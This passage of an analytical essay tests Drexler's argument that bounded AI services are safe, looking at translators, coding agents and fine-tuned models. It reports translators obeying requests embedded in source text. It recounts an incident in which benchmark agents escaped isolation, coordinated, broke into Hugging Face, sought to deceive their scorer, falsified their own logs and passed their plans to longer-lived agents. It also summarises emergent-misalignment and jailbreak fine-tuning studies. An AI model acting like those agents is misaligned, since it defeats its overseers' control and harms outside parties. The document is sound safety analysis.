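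In Pan and Yang's notation, these 12 language pairs are different tasks. Changing the output language changes the space of possible outputs, and changing the input language changes the domain. If the pairs had nothing in common, each would have had only about 23 million of the network's 278 million weights, and one would expect much worse translations than from a network of the same size trained on one pair. The small loss in quality suggests that most of what the network learned was useful for several pairs.

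Researchers found that Google's multilingual networks had similar internal representations for sentences with the same meaning, whatever the language, and well-separated ones for sentences with different meanings. Drexler concludes that the representations capture meaning in a form largely independent of any language.

If a multilingual translation network uses a representation shared by all its languages, it needs only one way of reading each language and one way of writing it. Ten languages form 90 pairs, counting each direction separately, but they need only ten ways of reading and ten of writing. An eleventh language adds 20 pairs but only one new way of reading and one of writing. This makes multilingual translation look more like one task than 90.

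Sharing between languages has limits, because a network can't learn the vocabulary of one language from texts in another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in the 2025 comparison and beat the other models in 14 language pairs. It was also the best system for English to Icelandic, but it trailed the human translation by 20 points, a gap that an average over all the languages would hide.

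The number of language pairs doesn't affect how bounded the objective is, since each of the 12 jobs ends when the system returns a text. It does matter in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, where the number of instances determines how much search a network learns. Treating the 12 pairs as 12 instances would probably overstate their variety, because the model assumes that instances have nothing in common.

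### Translators in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the best translator in the WMT comparison was a general model, and almost all of the 36 participating teams had also built their systems on language models. In 2019, Alexander had seen no reason to build a single AI that both translates languages and plays Go.

The teams adapted these models to different degrees. Kocmi and colleagues report that 23 entries changed a base model through further training, mostly *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Three more trained small add-on parts and left the model itself unchanged. Eight used written instructions, or *prompts*, and did no training.

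Fine-tuned translators could compete with much larger systems. Algharb, built from a general model with 14 billion weights, took first place for English to Chinese. Shy-hunyuan-MT, with seven billion weights, was the best entry among open models with fewer than 20 billion. Automatic scoring had placed it first overall for all but one language pair, but human evaluators ranked it considerably lower than the best systems. Developers often use automatic scores to choose training data or compare a model's outputs, so training may improve a system's scores more than its translations.

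Charles University also entered two networks with under a billion weights that it trained from scratch to translate. Neither appears in the human ranking.

WMT (2026) announced that it would add instructions to each text that year, for example to use a formal style, follow a glossary or preserve the structure of a web page. Ignoring an instruction counts as a translation error. *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the released data, counts 561,481 errors marked by human evaluators across 48 systems.

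General models again seem strong. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge ranks general-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. This ranking is weaker evidence than a human evaluation, and the judge's ranking of human translations is a reason for caution. It gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, and translations people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The judge may favor polished text, or it may penalize translations that depart from the structure of the original.

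Companies still release specialized translators, such as Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) and the multilingual family in *Hy-MT3* (2026). Users can therefore choose between general and dedicated models, but many dedicated models started out as general ones.

### Answering instead of translating

A chat model has learned to respond to what it reads. This usually does not interfere with translation, because a news report, for example, does not call for a response. It does interfere when the source text contains a question or a request, like the one about the invoice. The model then has to follow the user's instruction to translate but only translate the request in the source, although it receives both as text. The WMT rules for 2026 make this distinction more important, because a system now has to follow instructions in one part of its input while translating another.

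Developers try to keep language models from adding unwanted text to a translation by telling them to leave it out. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) instructs its model to output only the translation, without explanations, and asks again for a single translation with each text. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a study of fitting translations to their audience, asks for no extra commentary. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024), which is about unfaithful translations by language models, makes a similar request. A network trained only on pairs of sentences would not need these instructions.

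*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* also used an automatic judge to mark any output that was not a translation, including unrelated content. Such a check is weak evidence because it shows that the researchers thought the failure was possible, but not how often a translator answers or obeys its source text.

There are better measurements of a milder departure from instructions. The organizers of the 2025 comparison asked general models to translate whole documents and keep the paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 did this for 97.1% of the material, Claude 4 for 67.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B for 27.1%. Where a model failed, the organizers had it translate one paragraph at a time. Some failures came from limits on how much text a model can handle at once rather than from the model ignoring its instructions.

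Rare departures from the task are hard to train away because they barely change an average score. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 texts contain a request to the reader, and that a translator responds to 5% of these requests instead of translating them. If those ten texts score zero and the rest average 90 points, the overall average is 89.91. A developer who looks only at the average would hardly notice, and a small improvement in ordinary translations would outweigh the loss. Testing separately on texts that contain requests would reveal the problem.

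When a translator responds to the source text instead of translating it, the harm depends on where the output goes. A traveller who gets an answer instead of a translated sign will notice and try again. But if a company automatically translates emails from strangers and passes the results to another program, a translator that follows instructions in the emails gives their senders some control over what the company's software does.

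### Whether focus follows from optimization

Drexler's 2019 report calls a translator's focus on its task a "robust and natural consequence" of training and optimizing it for that task. The recent systems cast some doubt on this claim. Of the eight 2025 entries that did no training, five used general models, which translated because they were instructed to. The other three relied at least partly on models built for translation.

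Fine-tuned translators are closer to what Drexler had in mind, but they were first trained for something much broader. *ParroT* (2023) describes an early example, a language model that its developers fine-tuned on translations and human feedback. They added general instructions to the training data so that the model could still answer questions and write code. Even training on translations alone would not necessarily remove such abilities, because it only makes the model more likely to translate.

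Drexler expected a penalty on computation to remove abilities that a task doesn't need. This works when using an ability takes extra time, but it has much less effect on an unused ability stored in the weights. A standard network does about the same amount of computation for each word it writes, whatever abilities its weights store. A translation model with 14 billion weights therefore takes no longer to translate if it can also write poems, so a penalty on time would not remove that ability.

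A penalty on size would do more, because it removes whatever contributes least to a network's score. But this method is difficult to apply to translation, which needs so much general knowledge. A translator has to keep facts like the relative sizes of boxes and pens, and the same facts help it answer questions. Making it small enough to lose its other abilities may also make it worse at translating.

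Defenders of Drexler can reply that this applies to adapted general models, not to systems trained only for translation. Google's earlier translation systems learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. That training did not reward answering questions, so it did not push them to learn how. They could still mistranslate badly, but they would be failing at translation, not switching to another task.

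The reply defends Drexler's claim well as he stated it, because he was writing about optimization for a specific task. It does not help much with current systems, since few of the strongest translation systems are still trained only on translation. Developers adopted general models because broad training seems to make a model better at translation, though it also makes the model harder to confine.

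His case for safety does not depend entirely on the system always sticking to translation. A translator that answers a question instead of translating it has strayed from its task, but it has not acquired a long-term goal, and it still stops after producing its output. Without memory or tools, the worst it can do is return the wrong text. If a developer connects it to an email account, the same mistake could lead it to send a message.

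## Writing code

A service that writes programs is a harder test of the idea that bounded tasks are safe than translation is, although coding looks narrower in some ways. A program has effects whenever a computer runs it, even if nobody is watching, whereas a translation has none until somebody reads it or passes it on.

### A clear test of success

A coding system returns one type of output, the text of a program, which a computer can often check. Developers write *tests*, which run the program on inputs whose correct results they already know. Each test either passes or fails, which leaves no room for the kind of disagreement two good translators may have about a sentence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, notes that work in programming and mathematics is easy to check, which makes both fields natural targets for reinforcement learning. It found that progress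 had recently sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

Tests specify exactly what a program should do in the cases they include, but not in any others. Suppose a developer asks for a program that recognises leap years and tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. The rule "divisible by four" passes all three tests. So does a program that looks those three years up in a list. But the rule wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year, and the list has no entry for 2028.

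### No limit on the procedures

Sorting needs only one procedure, but a service that writes programs on request must be able to produce that procedure as well as others for planning a delivery route, calculating wages and compressing a photograph. A general-purpose programming language can express any procedure that a computer can carry out, so the possible requests cover everything a computer can do.

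Trying every possible program until one passes the tests is hopeless in practice, though this single procedure could perhaps cover all coding tasks, as a rule-finder might cover the grid puzzles. There are more than 10¹⁹⁷ possible programs of just 100 characters drawn from the 95 on a standard keyboard.

Coding also has a limit that no amount of computing power removes. Suppose a user asks the service for a program that prints "yes" if a given program P eventually stops and "no" if it runs for ever. The correct answer is always a one-line program that prints one of those two words. But a service that always chose correctly would determine, for every program, whether it stops. No procedure can do this, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Adding a finite number of special procedures for the difficult cases does not help, because a programmer could combine them all into one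 procedure. No finite set of algorithms is therefore enough for coding in full generality, whatever the computing budget.

Customers rarely ask for such programs, and real services handle a small part of this range. How small a part depends on the service.

### Three services that return code

A *formatter* tidies a program's layout without changing what the program does. It reads the program into a tree of its parts, then writes the tree out again with standard spacing and line breaks. One procedure handles every program in a given language. The developer can also check each result completely by reading the old and new versions into trees and comparing them, instead of relying on a few chosen cases as ordinary tests do.

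A query tool turns a question such as "Which customers in Leeds ordered more than twice last month?" into SQL, the standard language for getting information out of databases. It needs some of a translator's knowledge, because questions can be ambiguous. On 10 March, "last month" could mean February or the past thirty days, and the person asking may or may not want to count cancelled orders. But the tool does not have to invent a way of finding the customers, because an SQL query describes the wanted records and the database software works out how to find them.

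SQL also restricts what the tool can retrieve. Basic SQL, without an extension for repeated steps, cannot find every station that a traveller can reach from Leeds with any number of changes. But SQL can delete records, so a developer who wants a tool that only answers questions should connect it to the database through a read-only account. This prevents the tool from altering data even when it produces the wrong query.

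An agent that resolves issues works on a *repository*, the collection of files that make up a piece of software. It receives a complaint or request in ordinary language, reads files, runs commands, edits the code, runs the tests and returns a set of changes. For example, a user might report that the tax on some invoices is a penny out. If three items each carry 1.4 pence of tax, rounding each one gives a total of three pence, while rounding the sum of 4.2 gives four. The agent has to find where the software rounds and decide which method is right, which depends on tax rules. If forty other files use the same rounding function, a one-line change to it could fix the invoices but also alter the refunds.

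| Measure | Formatter | Query tool | Repository agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input domain | Narrow in kind: programs in one language | Wide: questions about anything in the database | Wide: requests in ordinary language, the whole repository and the results of its own commands |
| Output format | Program text | Program text | Program text |
| Objective scope | One file, in a moment | One question, with no lasting effect if access is read-only | One issue, but perhaps hours of work and changes that stay in use |
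| Required mappings | Unlimited: one for each program | Unlimited: one for each question and database | Unlimited: one for each issue and repository |
| Required algorithms | One for each language | Unknown, but the database does the searching | No limit: whatever the software does, the agent may have to write |

The output format is the same in all three columns, but from left to right the objective gets broader and the required solutions more varied. The label "writes code" is therefore almost useless in a safety argument. Every command the agent runs can also have effects before it returns any code, so its effects are not limited to its output. The code it returns may contain a security hole that no test covers. Fine-tuning a general model on insecure code can also change the model's behaviour well outside programming.

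### Using code for other work

How broad a coding agent's job is depends more on which files, accounts and programs it can reach than on the fact that it produces code. A language model can count the working days left before a deadline by writing and running a short program, and the user may never see the code. An agent that can run commands could similarly rename 4,000 photographs by date or merge a dozen departments' spreadsheets. It would need access to the files but no further training.

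OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's own coding agents had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring need not involve writing much code. These are internal estimates, and they cover AI research rather than office work in general.

### A measure of autonomy built from software tasks

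The best-known measure of how much AI systems can do unaided also comes from coding. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a figure called the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At the 50% horizon, the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

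To estimate a model's time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve in which the log-odds of the model's success fall linearly with the logarithm of the human time. For example, if a model's log-odds are 6 − log₂ t, where t is the human time in minutes, they are zero at 64 minutes. The model then succeeds on half of such tasks, so its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. It succeeds 88% of the time at 16 minutes and 12% at 256 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, and a model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes still fails some short tasks.

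*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6.

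The twelve-hour estimate is very uncertain because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The confidence interval runs from five to 66 hours, which is about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals, so the estimates do not depend entirely on one choice of tasks.

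In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart, which people often read as a measure of general autonomy, shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and judgement. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have a penalty for mistakes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also describes the restriction to software and research as an important limitation, and looks for similar trends in other areas, including self-driving and general computer use.

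Even within software, doubling the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling adds equal difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

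OpenAI's figures give some idea of how horizons compare with daily work. Between March and October 2026, estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. If a horizon is the length at which half the attempts succeed, these agents had a horizon of about three hours or less in October, eight months after METR put another company's model at twelve hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data of this kind that the benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is loose, because somebody at OpenAI has to estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and a researcher who knows the company's code will be faster than an outsider whom METR times on an unfamiliar problem. Still, the gap between the two organizations' figures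 and the rise within OpenAI's own are both too large to ignore.

METR has since widened its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research and reports that these are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

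METR's original tasks therefore required a wide range of solutions but had narrow criteria for success. A long time horizon on them is good evidence about work that a computer can check, but weaker evidence about work where the hard part is deciding what to do. The November results suggest that this difference is real.

### The service that builds services

Drexler counts building a new AI service as a bounded task. Coding is a large part of that task, which gives it a special role among AI services. A coding service could help make new translation services or new coding services, whereas a translation service cannot make another translation service.

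A bounded coding task can produce a program that keeps acting long after the task ends. For example, a shop might ask for a program that runs every night and deletes customer accounts unused for a year. Writing it takes ten minutes, and by any measure of objective scope the task is then over, but the program keeps deleting accounts for as long as somebody leaves it running. If the shop later moves its login records to a different system, every account may look unused, and the program will delete them all. This can happen even though nobody has a long-term goal and the coding service did what the shop asked.

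The product can also have a wider objective than the request. The newspaper that wants to judge its headline-picker by subscriptions five years from now could ask a coding service to write the training program. The service's objective is met once the code works, while the headline-picker's extends over five years.

A defender of bounded services can fairly reply that running a program is a separate decision from writing it. People or other services can test the program, check its permissions and refuse to release it. Safety then depends on the review rather than the coding task, and the review works only as long as reviewers can keep up with what the coding services produce.

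AI is already producing a lot for the companies that develop it. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose main figures are given in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive, which suggests that they overestimated its help or that other parts of the work sped up less.

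Human researchers still controlled the process and used the models largely as assistants, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR reports significant uncertainty about how to interpret that evidence.

### An evaluation that spread

Each of these services has a fairly clear goal. An incident in July 2026 tested whether a sufficiently precise goal would keep a system within bounds. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof of success. The objective was very precise, since the instructions allowed only that route and stated that any other would fail.

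OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

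The trouble started with tasks that had no solution. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness, an unplanned flaw. An agent that follows the rules on such a task scores zero, while one that cheats with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success has an expected score of 0.001 if the score includes no deduction for time, damage or breaking the rules. A deduction of 0.01 for leaving the permitted route would make cheating score worse than following the rules, but only if the scorer detected the violation.

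Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They did not submit them, because they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

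Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents may not have regarded any of this as hacking or cheating, and quoted OpenAI's statement that they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". But a month later METR reported, based on about 1,300 records that include the agents' written reasoning, that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. Some also developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained small, obvious tests of this, though METR could not rule out subtler ones.

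Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the others. METR attributes this cooperation to a belief that the group's research would be widely useful and to a general inclination to help other agents. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover the training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that alignment had failed as much as security. Much like the network that learned to seek doors or red things, these agents had learned to pursue something besides the flag for their current task.

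The incident also suggests that limits on each agent's time and memory may not prevent long plans. Each agent had a budget and would eventually stop, but the one that started the main message board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then gave out hundreds of assignments, and the project no longer depended on any one agent's memory or lifetime. It wound down when a large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

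METR's account also has limits. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, on records too long to read. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. These agents made mistakes that took time to catch, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but the account of the agents' motives is less so.

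### Whether a narrow service would have done the same

Drexler's defenders can fairly reply that the agents were not narrow services. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model sold to the public. The agents knew what Hugging Face was and had read the paper that described the benchmark. A system with no knowledge beyond the software it was given would have had no reason to look for the scorer or anyone's datasets.

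The evaluation also lacked most of the limits that Drexler asks for. It restricted the agents' purpose, but some had budgets for several days, and they could get out through a shared service that they needed for installing software. The score did not count side effects. The incident is therefore evidence against the belief that a clear test of success is enough, but much weaker evidence against Drexler's fuller set of bounds.

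But knowledge metering would be difficult to apply to this task. Breaking into software takes broad knowledge of programs and networks, and an agent has to write and run code to do it, so even a specialist would have most of the skills the attack used. Taking away the specialist's knowledge of companies and benchmarks might remove the motive, but it could also make the specialist less useful, since security workers often need to look things up. METR could not experiment on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so nobody outside the company could find out which parts of its training mattered.

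The remaining protections are outside the model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because the evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this. Neither protection depends on whether the model is narrow or general.

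## Fine-tuning a general model on one kind of answer

Most of the translators in the 2025 comparison were general models fine-tuned on translations. Companies make many other narrow services the same way, from a few thousand examples of one job. The examples are narrow in input domain and output format, but training on them may change the model more broadly.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

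The best-known evidence comes from an experiment first described in February 2025 and later published in a journal as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, none of which mentioned security. Every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which the code should accept only web addresses that belong to the user's company. A full stop in its search pattern matches any character, so the code would also accept an address like fake-mycompany.com.

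The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests, as the researchers expected. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it recommended crimes or praised Nazi ideology. The rate of such answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, and close to zero for the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

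According to the paper's supplement, another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. The researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned and left out incoherent answers.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions chosen for producing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). Even 6% is a lot for a model that previously gave no such answers to the selected questions, but neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer.

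### The same code for a good reason

Comparisons with two other models help explain what caused the change. The researchers fine-tuned one on secure code in the same way. For the other, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for code with a security flaw, for example to teach a class. Neither model became broadly misaligned.

The classroom comparison is more informative because the answers are identical. Code that secretly exposes a customer to attack harms the customer, while the same code helps a teacher who asked for it. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from both an answer's content and the intention it seems to imply. None of the four measures of a task would distinguish these two datasets. Both contain programming requests and return code, and both have an objective that goes no further than the answer.

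The third comparison was with *jailbreak* fine-tuning, which trains a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models complied with such requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The models that had learned to write insecure code mostly still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to innocent questions. So their misalignment is not just a loss of the safeguards that developers add.

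Betley and colleagues also tried data with even less variety, a set of 14,927 continuations of number sequences. They had GPT-4o write these after telling it to be evil, then removed that instruction from the data. Numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often. A model fine-tuned on these sequences also gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same form as the training data, starting with a list of numbers and asking for a short list in reply. Sequences from an ordinary GPT-4o had almost no effect.

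*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that number sequences from a misaligned model could still make another model misaligned after researchers banned 34 numbers with bad associations, even though a person reading through the dataset would find nothing wrong with it.

### Bad advice on medicine, money and cars

Edward Turner and colleagues later found the same effect with other narrow datasets, which contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that models trained on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect also appeared in much smaller models, some with only half a billion weights.

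For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either type of wrong answer in any of the fields made it misaligned, and the subtle errors had a slightly larger effect. Training on correct answers did not make it misaligned. A model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

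Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on a model called o3-mini. The model received a higher score when its own answers were wrong, and never saw bad answers written by anyone else. A score carries far less information than a full answer, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. They take this as a sign that the broad change is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains something close to it.

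*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports further rates for three kinds of bad advice, tested on 168 unrelated questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports rates for a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights.

| Narrow training data | Study | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
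| Insecure code | Betley and colleagues | 20% on eight selected questions |
| Insecure code | Betley and colleagues, as Schreiber and Goldstein report | 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance |
| Bad medical advice | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | 26.8% |
| Extreme sports | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | 27.3% |
| Risky financial advice | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | 34.5% |
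| Risky financial advice | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | 40.7% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, since the models and questions differ, but they show that bad advice tends to have a stronger effect than insecure code.

### Why training reaches the broad change first

The usual explanation has four steps, shown here for bad medical advice:

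1. Before fine-tuning, the model learned from a huge amount of text to write like many kinds of people, including careless and malicious ones.
2. The fine-tuning data contain only medical questions with bad answers. A local rule fits them ("give bad advice if the question is about medicine"), and so does a general disposition ("give harmful advice"). No example contradicts the general disposition, because the data include no other subjects.
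3. The general disposition requires one shift, in a direction that the model can already represent. The local rule requires the same shift and a condition that switches it on only for medicine.
4. Training changes the weights in small steps. The general shift improves the score on every example from the start, so training reaches it first.

Soligo and Turner, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tried to train a model to give bad advice only on medical questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave a model that answered medical questions badly about 60% of the time and general questions badly about 40% of the time. They then mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the dataset was bad medical advice. The misalignment disappeared only when they diluted the bad advice to a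 twelfth of the dataset, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Adding a penalty during training confined the change to medical advice. The penalty applied to any difference between the model's predictions on non-medical questions and those of the original model. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A confined change is therefore possible, but in this case it required extra data from outside the domain and a training objective that explicitly penalized changes there.

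Soligo and Turner compared the two versions. The general version had a lower loss on the medical training data, although it needed a smaller change to the weights. Its loss also rose more slowly when they added random noise to that change. When they removed the penalty and continued training the confined model, it became broadly misaligned again.

A model that is harmful about everything does better at the narrow task of giving bad medical advice than a model whose harm is confined to medicine, which is odd. When a reader of their post asked about this, a member of the research team suggested that the loss could explain it. The loss for one answer is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it, so a single very unlikely answer raises the average loss a lot. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.69. Suppose the confined model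 gives 0.6 when it recognises a question as medical, but fails to recognise 5% of them and then gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001. Its loss is 0.51 on most questions and 6.91 on the rest, so its average is 0.83, which is worse than the general model's even though it does better on 95% of the questions.

The reader objected that language models recognise medical questions very well, so the condition should rarely fail. That seems right for a finished model, but a condition that training is still building could fail often. By the time it became reliable, the general shift might already fit most of the training data. Soligo and Turner had not tested this explanation, and they say it is still an open question why models represent misalignment so efficiently.

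The result resembles the argument that pressure towards short descriptions can turn training on one maze into a program for all mazes, except that here the length is measured from what the model has already learned. In Chollet's notation, H(s|t) is how much more must be written to describe s, given t. If t is a model trained on the public web, a general disposition to do harm may need very little more, while a disposition to do harm only in medicine may also need that condition specified. The size of the weight change is only a rough stand-in for description length. None of this requires a learned optimizer. A model can give harmful answers without searching for ways to do harm, and Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

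### When there are very few examples

In the regression experiments, networks that trained on few rules memorized them, and something similar happens here. Soligo and Turner kept the misalignment narrow without the penalty by training repeatedly on a tiny number of distinct examples. The limit was about four examples for the smallest possible add-on to the model and between 15 and 25 for a larger one. With five examples, the smallest add-on sometimes made the model broadly misaligned.

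These models were not very useful for the narrow task. They gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin. A very small dataset can therefore keep the change narrow because it teaches little beyond the examples themselves, but one large enough to teach the skill also teaches the misaligned disposition.

### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the disposition inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to break up a model's internal numbers into *features*, each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of text. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad data, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether the model would become misaligned.

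The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models removed most of the misalignment. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. This makes sense, because when text on the web confidently recommends never seeing a doctor, it is often a joke.

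Some of the reasoning models also mentioned such characters. After training that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy persona".

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the claim that the disposition was there beforehand. The study extracted the persona from a model before a misaligned version existed, then intervened on it to test whether it caused the effect. Earlier work had mostly found the pattern by examining models that were already misaligned, which made it harder to tell cause from consequence.

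The word "persona" oversimplifies these changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classifies the 200 features that changed most in each direction and finds that most have no obvious connection to alignment, but concern the structure of a conversation or particular words. Among the rest, features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became stronger, and features for refusing requests and for empathy became weaker.

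### Closeness to the training data

Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation and argue that the effect is ordinary generalization, which is strongest for inputs that resemble the training data. They measured how far 822 questions from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a harmful answer was possible, were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance increased.

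They also rewrote datasets in another format without changing the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into the output of short programs, and insecure code into an answer to someone asking for advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Some of the difference between insecure code and bad advice may therefore come from format, since the test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks.

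In a third experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether a model has a single direction for misalignment. They took the direction that insecure code had produced and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. The copy's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, though it should have fallen if both datasets had led to the same disposition. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

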